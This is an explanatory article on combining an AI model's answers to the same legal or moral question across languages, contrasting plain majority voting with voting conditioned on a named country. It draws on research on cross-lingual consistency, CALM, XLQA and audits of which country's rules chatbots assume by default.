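# Locale-conditioned aggregation of AI answers on law and morals

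## Language, country and the two ways of combining answers

Locale-conditioned aggregation is a method for combining the answers an AI language model gives to one question asked in several languages. The asker states which country, legal system or community the answer should follow the rules of, includes that statement with the question in each language, and combines only answers to prompts with the same statement. The main alternative is plain majority voting, in which the asker names no place, collects one answer per language and takes the most common answer as the verdict for everyone.

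The choice between the methods matters most in law and morals, where models often give German and Japanese speakers different answers to the same question. Sometimes the model has made a mistake in one language, and sometimes German and Japanese law really do differ and the model has guessed the country from the language. Someone who sees only a yes in one language and a no in the other can't tell these cases apart, but the mistake should be corrected and the legal difference kept.

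The frame is the country, legal system or community whose rules or norms an answer should follow, and the prompt language is the language of the question. If a German engineer living in Osaka asks in German about her Japanese lease, the prompt language is German and the frame is Japan. If she doesn't mention Japan, the model uses a default frame, which is the country it assumes when the prompt names none.

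### Checking answers without an answer key

Testers normally grade a model against an answer key, but many legal and moral questions don't have one. A court that jails a suspect never learns whether he would have offended again, and competent people disagree about what a fair decision would have been. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing whether any single answer is correct. For example, if a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

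Their general rule is that if some inputs stand in a relation P, the true answers to them, whatever those are, must stand in a relation Q. A model whose answers break Q on inputs that satisfy P has made at least one error. Fluri and colleagues found such errors when they used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo as a judge of bail. It was sometimes more likely to grant bail after they added crimes to a suspect's record. They also found errors in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns, which doesn't change who is winning, and compared the engine's evaluations. On a scale from −1 to 1, the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

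Translation gives testers a relation of this kind that is easy to use. If two prompts are translations of each other, their true answers should match, so a mismatch exposes an error. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to train models on reasoning problems. It converts final answers into a shared form, such as a number, so that they can be compared across languages. It then moves the distribution of answers in each language towards a common target, which can be the English distribution or the distribution pooled over all languages. This is a reasonable goal for problems that have the same answer everywhere.

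The argument assumes that a true answer exists but is unknown, as Fluri and colleagues state explicitly. Some questions are place-dependent, meaning that their correct answer differs between countries or communities. For example, "May a 19-year-old buy whisky?" has no true answer until a country is specified. When prompts asking such a question are translations of each other, their answers need not match.

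### Differences that are not errors

Medical researchers have debated this openly, and Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, divide the medical literature into two stances. Researchers who take the consistency stance hold that correct medical answers do not depend on language. They usually translate an existing set of exam questions, keep the original answers as the key and score every different answer as an error. Researchers who take the adaptation stance hold that correct answers may differ with the setting, and they cite clinical guidelines as evidence. For example, American guidance on osteoporosis combines a bone-density measurement with a fracture calculator of about ten variables, while the German-speaking countries use a tool with some fifty further variables. Bui and colleagues also report that a chatbot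 lost marks for giving Indian women dietary advice suited to India, because the grading scheme relied on a list of fish sold in the American market.

They then asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the stances. Only 19.2% of anthropologists chose consistency, compared with 53.7% of medical professionals and 61.2% of researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds these systems. Among medical professionals, 57% in the United States chose adaptation, and 35% in Germany did. The sample covers three rich Western countries, and a forced choice cannot show whether respondents were thinking of the content of the advice or its tone.

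Respondents who picked adaptation endorsed answers that follow the medical approaches of the culture belonging to the language used. Yet Bui and colleagues warn that language is a poor guide to culture, since a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca and a patient in Buenos Aires may all write in Spanish. Neither option in the questionnaire had the asker name a country and the model answer for that country in every language. Researchers have also not yet built a medical benchmark that separates items on which languages should agree, such as how a drug works, from those that may vary, such as screening schedules. A tester who has only the answers therefore cannot look up whether two languages should agree on a given item.

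### The two rules

Let x be a question, l a language from a chosen set L, and a(x, l) the model's answer to x when the prompt is in l and names no country. Plain majority voting computes

V(x) = the most common answer among the a(x, l), for all l in L.

It counts every pair of languages with different answers as a fault. Locale-conditioned aggregation adds the frame f to the prompt. Now a(x, f, l) is the answer to x under the rules of f, asked in l, and

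V(x, f) = the most common answer among the a(x, f, l), for all l in L.

The conditioned rule gives one verdict for each frame and counts disagreement as a fault only when prompts in different languages state the same frame but get different answers. In the terms of Fluri and colleagues, the rule tightens P, the condition two prompts must satisfy. The prompts must be translations of each other and also name the same frame, in which case their true answers must match.

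Plain voting is already used for factual questions. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model a list of answers from different languages and instructs it to choose the most frequent one as correct. This instruction does not allow for two correct answers.

Both formulas need a few more details before anyone can apply them. "Most common" requires a policy on ties, which affects how many questions get a verdict. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) compares several policies on multiple-choice questions with four options. With the model Qwen, a plurality rule, under which the largest group of languages wins, left 141 of 1,394 questions without a usable verdict. A strict majority rule, which requires more than half, left 465. Refusals also need a policy, because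 dropping them can make a model look more decided than it is.

Swiss ballot questions show how much real models disagree within a frame, and why refusals matter. Swiss citizens vote on the same proposals whichever national language they speak, so the frame stays fixed while the language changes. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports the answers of eight models to ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Mistral chose yes on 17% of the questions in German and on 82% in Romansh. It also refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers. Counting each refusal as a no would lower it to roughly 48%, which is still far above the 17% in German.

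Nobody can look up the correct vote on a ballot proposal, so these disagreements do not involve false statements of law. They still mean that a Romansh speaker and a German speaker with the same ballot paper would get different advice. One could object that French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often do vote differently, so the language region is the proper frame. The conditioned rule can accommodate that view if the tester writes the region into the prompt.

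A more serious doubt is whether a model uses the frame it is given. Bui and colleagues gave eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the persona of a professional from a particular country and asked them their survey question. Changing the country barely affected the answers, but changing the prompt language had a clear effect. With medical personas, the models chose consistency 84% of the time in English, 79% in Spanish and 69% in German. That experiment concerned opinions, and a model may well handle "under German law" better than "you are a German doctor". But if a model ignores the stated frame, the answers a(x, f, l) are all default-frame answers, and combining them by frame achieves nothing.

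### May a 19-year-old buy whisky?

The law in three countries provides an example where the correct answers are known. In the United States the answer is no, because every state sets the minimum age for buying alcohol, including spirits, at 21. States choose the age themselves, but under the U.S. Code's *National minimum drinking age* (2024), a state loses 8% of certain highway funds if it lets people under 21 buy alcohol.

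In Germany, the answer is yes. Beer and wine are legal from 16, and shops may sell spirits only to people aged 18 or over. The German cabinet agreed in August 2026 to abolish an exception that allows younger teenagers to drink with a parent, but Deutschlandfunk's *Ende der Ausnahmeregelung* (2026) notes that the change does not affect the restriction of spirits to adults.

In Japan the answer is no, because the drinking age is still 20. The country lowered the age of adulthood from 20 to 18 on 1 April 2022. In *民法（成年年齢関係）改正 Ｑ&Ａ*, a question-and-answer sheet on the reform, Japan's Ministry of Justice explains that the limits for alcohol, tobacco and betting on races stayed at 20 because of worries about health and gambling addiction. The old statute on drinking had the word "minors" in its title, and the reform retitled it, according to the ministry's *成年年齢の引下げに伴う年齢要件の変更について*, a table of the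 age limits that did and did not change. A model could easily combine an older text, in which minors may not drink, with a newer one, in which a minor is a person under 18, and wrongly conclude that the drinking age is 18.

The model's answers in this example are invented. Asked without a frame, the question gets no in English, yes in German and yes in Japanese. The Japanese answer is wrong because it uses the age of adulthood instead of the drinking age. No single answer can be right in all three countries. Plain voting returns yes by two to one, which is right only for Germany and overrules an English answer that was correct for an American. If the Japanese answer had been correct, the vote would have been no, which is right for the United States and Japan but wrong for Germany.

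Next, the tester asks about each country in all three languages.

| Law named in the prompt | Asked in English | Asked in German | Asked in Japanese | Combined answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | no | no | no | no | no (21) |
| Germany | yes | yes | no | yes | yes (18 for spirits) |
| Japan | yes | yes | yes | yes | no (20) |

The table holds nine answers, five yes and four no. They form 36 pairs, of which 5 × 4 = 20 disagree. A tester who treated every difference as a fault would investigate all 20. The conditioned rule flags only two, both in the German row, where the no from the Japanese prompt disagrees with the two yes answers.

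| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3 | 0 |
| Within Germany | 3 | 2 |
| Within Japan | 3 | 0 |
| United States with Germany | 9 | 6 |
| United States with Japan | 9 | 9 |
| Germany with Japan | 9 | 3 |

This gets two countries right, flags one real inconsistency and misses one error. The flag is useful because it shows where the problem occurs, which is when the model handles German law in Japanese. The majority answer in the German row is still yes, so the error doesn't change the verdict there.

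The other 18 disagreements are between-frame differences, and the conditioned rule sets them all aside. Six of them, between the American no and the German yes, correctly reflect the two laws, which is the kind of difference the method is meant to protect. The nine between the United States and Japan are spurious, because a 19-year-old may not buy whisky in either country. In the last three, between Germany and Japan, both answers are wrong. A person who knows the statutes can separate the six from the other 12 in a minute, but a procedure that only counts agreement cannot, because nothing in the answers themselves distinguishes them.

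### Shared errors

The Japanese row contains a shared error, in which the model gives the same wrong answer in every language. Agreement tests cannot detect this, and anyone who treats agreement as confidence will rank the wrong Japanese verdict (three out of three) above the correct German one (two out of three).

To avoid rewarding a model for being wrong in two languages at once, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims that the model judges correctly in English and measures the share that it also judges correctly in another language. This requires an answer key for the English judgments, but the reason for comparing languages was the lack of such a key.

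Other work instead uses agreement in place of an answer key. For each cultural question, *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) draws several answers in English and several in a local language, and measures how similar the answers are within each language. It treats the language with the more uniform answers as the stronger one and takes that language's most typical answer as the truth. That answer is then machine-translated and used as the training target for the weaker language. This makes sense if a model tends to answer more consistently when it knows the answer. But if its answers are consistently wrong in one language and right but less consistent in the other, the procedure teaches it the error, and the whisky model's consistent answer about Japan would easily pass this filter.

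Fluri and colleagues, using terms from software testing, prefer soundness, where every reported violation is a real fault, to completeness, where the test finds every fault. The conditioned rule makes the same choice. For it to be sound, the frames must be narrow enough and the translations exact. "Under American law" is narrow enough for a question about buying whisky only because every state sets the minimum age at 21. Translating "whisky" as "alcohol" would create a false alarm in Germany for a 17-year-old, who may buy beer but not spirits.

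### The cost in prompts

The conditioned rule needs one prompt for each combination of frame and language, while the plain vote needs one per language. The whisky question therefore takes 3 × 3 = 9 prompts under the conditioned rule and 3 under the plain vote. With fifty countries and twenty languages, each question would take 1,000 prompts instead of 20. Testers usually have to repeat each prompt as well, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random and can contradict themselves within one language. Five repetitions would raise the whisky totals to 45 and 15, but the ratio between the methods would still equal the number of frames.

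This burden falls on auditors and developers, who want to cover every country. A single user whose country is known needs only one frame, so three languages require three prompts under either rule. Knowing the country is the harder requirement. Bui and colleagues observe that users often leave out details such as their health system or local guidelines, and people with legal questions presumably do the same.

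### Training a model on the outcome of a vote

Developers who do not want to run a vote for every user can run it once, in advance, and train the model on the result. The usual tool is preference training, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers so that it comes to favour the preferred one. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to score well. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, points out that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can spoil the outcome. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method known as DPO, which removes that stage. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer r, and training lowers the quantity

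loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(r) / π₀(r) ) ] ).

Here π(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, π₀(w) is the probability that a fixed copy of the original model gives it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that comparing the model with the original copy keeps it from drifting too far. β sets how strongly the model is held to the original.

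The formula has no term for truth. Training makes whichever answer the developer labels as preferred more likely, so the result depends on where the labels come from. In the whisky example, the plain vote supplies one pair, for the English prompt, with "yes" preferred and "no" rejected. Training on it would push the model towards telling Americans that a 19-year-old may buy whisky, replacing its only correct answer about the United States. The conditioned vote also supplies one pair, for the question about German law in Japanese, with "yes" correctly preferred. The Japanese row is unanimous and supplies no pair, so training would not correct the model's wrong answer about Japan.

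## Voting across languages when a question has one answer: CALM and XLQA

Plain voting fails on the whisky question because the correct answer changes at the border. Many other questions have the same answer everywhere. An antibiotic that kills a bacterium in Lyon also kills it in Chengdu, so it makes sense to pool French and Chinese answers about it. *CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method. It starts from the observation that a model can often retrieve a fact in one language but not in another. Voting can keep what a model knows only in Chinese or French, while some other methods discard it by training the model to match its own English answers in every language.

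Wang and colleagues limit the method to what they call culture-independent questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MEDQA contains medical exam questions from China and the United States, and X-CSQA tests common sense.

### How CALM trains on a vote

CALM starts with an English exam question and uses Google Translate to produce Chinese and French versions. The model answers each version three times, explaining its reasoning before it picks an option, which gives nine answers. Answers that pick the most common option are labeled preferred, whether or not that option is correct, and the rest are labeled rejected. CALM then pairs preferred answers with rejected ones, translating the preferred answer where necessary so that both are in the same language, and trains the model on the pairs with DPO.

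CALM gives each sample a vote, rather than each language. A language in which the model picks the same option three times therefore has more influence than one in which its answers vary. When Llama-3-8B answered MEDQA questions, 58.2% of the winning answers were in English, 24.8% in French and 17.1% in Chinese.

Wang and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 3.76 percentage points on MEDQA and 5.55 on X-CSQA, though the rows of their results table give slightly less, about 3.4 and 5. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and, on MEDQA only, Self-RAG, a model that looks up reference texts before answering. Llama's improvement on X-CSQA came mostly outside English, with accuracy rising from 73.1% to 74.1% in English and from 52.1% to 57.6% in Chinese. Its score for consistency across languages also rose, from 57.7 to 61.1.

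These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and Wang and colleagues note that they lacked the computing power for larger ones. Voting can only change a model where its answers differ between languages, so it would have much less effect on GPT-5.4, which rarely changed its Swiss ballot answers with the language.

### Why the vote helps only a little

The voted answer was more accurate than the best single language in every setting that Wang and colleagues tried, but they call the improvement modest. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in three languages, is right with probability p in each, and makes its mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability

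p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Suppose three languages vote independently on a two-option question, and each is right with probability p. If p is 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, a gain of less than five points. Voting lowers accuracy when p is 0.45, because the majority is then right only 42.5% of the time. Voting works better with four or five options, because wrong votes scatter over several of them. However, the languages of one model share most of their parameters and much of their training text, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain.

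Many of the preferred answers in CALM's training data are therefore wrong. One question asks what a farmer who can raise a good chicken isn't yet ready to "move up" to. The correct answer is a cow, but the vote produced a pair with a rooster as the preferred answer and a hen as the rejected one. Wang and colleagues argue that such a pair can still teach the model something, because the explanation for the preferred answer correctly treats moving up as taking on a harder task. One example is weak support for that claim. Noisy votes can also help for a simpler reason. A pair improves the model if the preferred answer is right and damages it if the rejected answer was right. If both are wrong, as with the rooster and the hen, accuracy hardly changes, so a vote that is wrong half the time can still do more good than harm.

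Wang and colleagues also compared the vote with true labels and found little difference. Llama reached 63.5% on the English MEDQA questions after ordinary CALM training and 62.5% after training with true labels. On X-CSQA, Mistral scored higher with true labels than with the vote in English (73.2% against 68.1%) and lower in Chinese (51.8% against 56.8%). But the version with true labels only removed the pairs in which the vote was wrong, without replacing them with pairs that preferred the correct answer, so the model never learned from the questions that the majority got wrong.

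### What later comparisons found

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, ran a stricter comparison. They trained five models on general-knowledge questions in 12 languages. The true-label baseline used the correct answer as the preferred one for every question. They also tested their own method, direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which needs no labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, in languages other than English.

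| Model | Voted answers (CALM) | True answers (DPO) | DCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.1 | +13.9 | +9.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.0 | +3.4 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.1 | +4.2 | +1.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | −2.1 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −5.0 | +8.8 | +7.6 |

True answers beat voted ones on every model, by 3.4 to 13.8 points. CALM made all five models more consistent, by 0.3 to 4.2 points, but made three of them less accurate. It did not improve any of the five in English.

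DCO uses no labels but does better than the vote because it takes confidence into account. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to all the options in two languages and trains towards a compromise close to their product. Extended to three languages, this idea can give a different answer from the vote. Suppose the model in English gives option A a probability of 0.90 and option B 0.04, while in two other languages it is nearly guessing, with 0.25 for A and 0.35 for B. The vote picks B by two to one. The products are 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.056 for A and 0.04 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.005 for B, so A wins. This works if models are less certain when they are wrong, which Liu and colleagues confirmed for Qwen2.5-14B.

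They blame CALM's weak results on languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Yoruba, in which a model guesses almost at random and makes the vote less accurate. But they left both languages out of this experiment, so those two can't explain the losses in the table.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, tested CALM again on three models, including Aya-Expanse-8B from the table above, and on three sets of questions in up to 17 languages. Consistency rose by 0.05 to 2.36 points, and accuracy changed by −0.57 to +2.07 points. Only 38.6% to 59.5% of the voted answers in the training pairs matched the answer key, partly because CALM makes no pair from a question on which all languages agree, which leaves the harder questions. Jirui Qi, who led this second comparison, also helped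 invent DCO, and two other researchers worked on both, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

A plain vote is thus a weak training signal even for questions with one correct answer, and it is unsafe for other questions. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures, yet *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* extends voting to cultural questions. Wang and colleagues avoided the issue by choosing question sets that looked safe to vote on. Even medical exams from two countries may not be entirely safe, given how much the guidelines on osteoporosis differ. Someone has to decide which questions have one answer before using a vote.

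### How XLQA sorts questions

In *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee (2025) tried to make this decision for 3,000 trivia questions. They took English questions from existing test sets and had GPT-4.1 translate them into seven other languages and back into English. They dropped a question if GPT-4.1 judged that any translation had changed its meaning.

Next, Roh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer each version using web search. They instructed it to give the answer that fits a region where the language is mainly spoken, or the generally accepted answer if the question doesn't depend on culture. If an answer in any language differed in meaning from the English one, the question became a candidate for the place-dependent group. Three speakers of each language then judged whether the answers were correct and whether the question depended on place. The researchers kept a question only if at least two of the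 three agreed on both points.

They classified 2,356 of the 3,000 questions as place-dependent. That is 78.5%, although the paper prints 73.9%, which would fit a total of about 3,190 questions. They divided the 2,356 into four types:

- 1,032 in which speakers of different languages may have different people or things in mind
- 512 about awards, television and other cultural references
- 431 about facts that sources report differently
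- 381 vague questions

The share seems far too high. One of the questions labeled place-dependent is "Who wrote the Book of Lamentations?" Tradition credits the prophet Jeremiah and many modern scholars disagree, but people in every country can find both views. Another asks who coaches the Toronto Raptors, a basketball team that has the same coach wherever the question is asked. Different answers to these questions probably come from outdated or conflicting sources. Roh and colleagues treated different answers as a sign that a question depends on place, but someone checking a model would also treat them as a sign of error.

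The human check doesn't fully solve this. All three annotators agreed on place-dependence in 84.7% of cases, but they were judging questions that GPT-4.1's answers had already flagged. If each annotator had said yes to a random 95% of those questions, all three would have agreed about 86% of the time. A question could also land in the place-independent group simply because GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in eight languages. If that answer was a shared error, as with the drinking age in Japan, the question is in the wrong group and no annotator had a reason to look at it.

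Models scored about twice as well on the place-independent questions. Gemma 3 12B matched the reference answer exactly on 42.7% of them and on 20.1% of the place-dependent ones. Qwen3 14B scored 38.8% and 15.0%, and EXAONE 7.8B, a Korean model, scored 20.3% and 8.1%. Gemma also did worse on the place-dependent questions in English, the language of the original questions, scoring 37.7% against 59.1%. Missing local knowledge therefore explains only part of the gap, and the place-dependent group must also contain harder or vaguer questions. GPT-4.1 scored 88.4% overall, but it had written the candidate answers.

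Other researchers sort questions in ways that depend less on a model. *Location Not Found* (2026) starts with 44 questions chosen because their answers differ between countries. Sixteen human annotators supplied the answers for 49 places, and a second annotator checked each one. *MAPLE* (2026) uses an easily tested definition, which counts a question as place-dependent if its answer changes when the place changes, as with "Which grades are primary school?" The test set pairs each such question with a second place where the correct answer is different. This method requires verified answers for two places and is slower than asking a model, but a disagreement between languages can't put a question in the wrong group.

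### Differences between frames need a reason

The conditioned rule so far compares only answers with the same frame. Place-independent questions allow a second comparison. Let T(x, f) be the true answer to question x under frame f. If x is place-independent, T(x, f) is the same for every frame, so the combined answers V(x, f) and V(x, g) for any two frames f and g must match. If they don't, at least one is wrong. The full rule then has two parts:

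1. Under the same frame, answers in all languages must agree.
2. Under different frames, the combined answers must also agree, unless someone can state a reason why the true answers differ.

The second part requires a reason because the label "place-dependent" may be wrong, as XLQA shows. The reason can be a statute that differs between the two countries or a documented norm. It has to explain both answers, so different laws aren't enough if they lead to the same result. It also has to come from outside the model, since a model that has given two conflicting answers can easily invent a statute to justify them.

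In the whisky example, the age limits justify answering no for the United States and yes for Germany. But the American and Japanese limits both rule out a 19-year-old, so the no for the United States and the yes for Japan can't both be right. Comparing these answers reveals the shared error about Japan, which comparing languages within a frame could not.

The rule requires no reason when two frames agree, so errors can go unnoticed. Germany and Japan both got a yes, so nobody would have looked up Japanese law if those had been the only two frames. The error came to light only because the American answer differed.

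Stating reasons also takes work. Fifty countries make 1,225 pairs to compare, though the tester needs at most fifty sources, one per country. For questions whose answers vary by country, such as drinking ages, this is close to writing the answer key that consistency checks were supposed to replace. The checks save work on questions whose answers don't depend on place, because when all fifty frames agree on how a drug works, the tester has nothing to look up.

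Some differences disappear when the tester rewrites the question. Roh and colleagues asked how long it took to build the "Twin Towers". The English answer was 11 years, for the World Trade Center in New York. The Korean answer was 4 years, for the LG Twin Towers in Seoul, and the Chinese answer was 6 years, for a complex in Tianjin. Country only affects which building people think of, so once the question names the building, every frame should give the same number.

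### When a question lands in the wrong group

Sorting mistakes have different costs depending on whether the sorted questions are for training a model or for auditing one.

| Mistake | In training | In an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Place-dependent question treated as place-independent | The model learns one country's answer for everyone | A false alarm, which a statute or norm can clear |
| Place-independent question treated as place-dependent | The question drops out of the training data | A real error may go unnoticed |

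The first mistake could happen with "What is the emergency number?", a question that *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) uses to illustrate the danger of making languages agree. If most languages answer 911, training on a plain vote would teach the model that number for Germany too, where the correct number is 112. An auditor who made the same mistake would see 911 for the United States and 112 for Germany, find that the answers differ because the countries have different emergency numbers, and move the question to the other group.

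Training can also do damage on questions that were never in the training data. Han and colleagues tested four methods, none of them based on voting, for bringing the languages of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model closer together. All four raised its average score on academic questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but lowered its score on questions about local life, by up to 3.4 points. Qi and colleagues found less damage when they used DCO to train models only on questions whose answers don't depend on place. On questions whose correct answers differ between English and Chinese or between English and Persian, Qwen2.5-7B lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy. On open-ended questions about everyday life, one model lost 4.3 points outside English, but most changes were under one point.

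Neither team named a country in its test prompts, so the language was the models' only clue to which country was meant. A lower score could mean that a model has lost information about Greek customs, or only that it no longer treats a question in Greek as being about Greece. The first problem would harm everyone who asks about Greece, whereas a user could fix the second by naming the country. Running the same tests with the country in the prompt would show which problem caused the lower score.

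The Book of Lamentations is an example of the opposite mistake. If an auditor accepts XLQA's label and the model names different authors for Korea and Russia, the auditor will treat the difference as legitimate and nobody will investigate it. Requiring a stated reason prevents this, since no Korean or Russian statute or norm determines who wrote the book. The same mistake does much less harm in training, because the model only misses one example.

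A developer who is unsure about a question should therefore treat it as place-dependent and leave it out of the vote, while an auditor should treat it as place-independent until someone supplies a reason. Automatic sorting could reduce the number of doubtful cases. Qi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of question using their wording or the model's internal representations. But they had only about 125 questions for each pair of languages, each described by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with so little data a classifier can separate almost any two groups, even random ones. They also caution that the classifier may have relied on differences in names, templates or translation style, in which case it would fail on questions from another source.

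## Chatbots that infer the country from the language of the question

Classifying a question as place-dependent doesn't identify which place the asker has in mind. If the asker doesn't say, the model answers under its default frame. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) measured how much that default depends on the language of the prompt.

The study used 60 prompts on subjects such as the minimum wage, pensions, patient rights and food inspections. Each is a short phrase, like "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", that names no country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher produced matching versions in English and Mandarin Chinese. Four of the seven models tested come from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

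Wang and Suresh also varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They ran every question with no system prompt, with one instructing the model to act as a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and with one instructing it to give a single best answer. This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 responses.

A bilingual annotator read every response and labeled it by the country whose rules it used. A response about federal tax brackets and the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American. A response that gave both American and Chinese brackets counted as "several countries", and one that described what most countries do without naming any counted as generic.

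### Which country's rules the answers used

The table shows the percentage of responses with each label when there was no system prompt and when the system prompt demanded one answer.

| System prompt | Developers | Prompt language | American rules | Chinese rules | Another country | Several countries | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
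| None | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

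When the system prompt demanded one answer, the seven models together applied American rules to 74.5% of English prompts and Chinese rules to 53.3% of Chinese prompts. The language of the prompt mattered much more than the developer's nationality. When asked in English for one answer, the Chinese models used American rules more often than the American models did. Every model leaned the same way under every system prompt, but to different degrees. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American rules for 25.0% of the English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash for 53.9%.

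Without a system prompt, the models were more cautious about assuming a country in English than in Chinese. Most English answers compared countries or stayed generic, while the Chinese models answered directly with Chinese rules for 61.7% of the Chinese prompts. Asking for a concise answer changed little. With that request, the American models gave American rules in 30.0% of their English answers and Chinese rules in 44.6% of their Chinese answers.

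Wang and Suresh describe the demand for one answer as pressure to commit to a single country. That fits the English results, where the American models' share of single-country answers rose from 30.4% to 91.6%, but not the results for Chinese models answering in Chinese. Their share fell from 63.4% to 52.8%, while generic answers became much more common. Perhaps a one-line answer has no room for the agency names that would have revealed a country.

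### How much the audit can prove

To check the labels, a second bilingual coder relabeled 150 responses drawn from every combination of model, language and system prompt. The two coders agreed on 125. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.78. Neither coder knew which model had written a response, but both could see its language, so they weren't blind in the comparison between languages, which mattered most.

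Coding mistakes are still unlikely to explain the result. In both groups of models and under all three system prompts, Chinese rules were at least 42 percentage points more common in Chinese answers than in English ones. The smallest gap for American rules was 15 points (95% interval 5.6 to 24.4), for the Chinese models with no system prompt.

Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone causes the difference. The prompts also differ in their wording, and companies may add hidden instructions that adapt answers to a region. The prompts do contain regional clues that a model could have picked up. The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the prompt on administrative appeals contains 行政复议, a term from the title of a mainland Chinese statute. The English versions use the American spelling "labor".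 The training data may contribute too, since English web text comes disproportionately from American settings, but its effect can't be separated from the others in this audit.

A Chinese speaker who pays tax in Canada and types a question in simplified characters faces the same risk of getting an answer for the wrong country whether the chatbot reacts to the language, the script or a hidden instruction.

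Short phrases are also unlike most real questions. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on English requests for information that people had sent to chatbots. When the request gave no sign of a country, the answers assumed an American setting in 9.1% of cases without web search and 13.1% with it. These rates are much lower than in the audit, partly because many real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, don't depend on a country. The true rates may be higher, because an AI judge did the labeling and, in a check covering all the faults in the study, found only 75% of those that human annotators had found.

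### Two biases in twelve languages

An audit in English and Chinese can't show how models answer in Indonesian, or which Spanish-speaking country their Spanish answers apply to. *Location Not Found* covers both with LocQA, a set of 44 questions in 12 languages whose answers depend on the place, such as when the fiscal year starts and how old a driver must be. The number of countries per language ranges from one for Japanese to 20 for Spanish. The paper tested 32 models on the questions with no further instructions.

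The first bias is a pull towards the United States in languages other than English. It equals

B(US) = observed share − expected share.

The observed share is the fraction of questions on which the model's answer includes the American answer. The expected share is how often the American answer would appear if the model picked a country at random from those that speak the language. The bias is the observed share minus the expected share, because countries sometimes share an answer. A model that says in Indonesian that the drinking age is 21 may be right about Indonesia, where the age is also 21. On average the observed share was 50% and the expected share 26%, a bias of 0.24. The bias was close to zero for Falcon 3 and reached 0.42 for Grok 4.

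This measure counts an answer as American even if it gives the correct local answer first. Responses that added the American answer to the local one were the largest group, at 17.5% of all responses. For example, a model asked in Korean for an international dialing code listed South Korea's code along with those of the United States and Japan. Another 6.5% replaced the local fact with the American one. In a further 8.7%, the language is used in several countries and the model chose the option that matches the United States. The last two groups total about 15% and better indicate how often a user could be misled.

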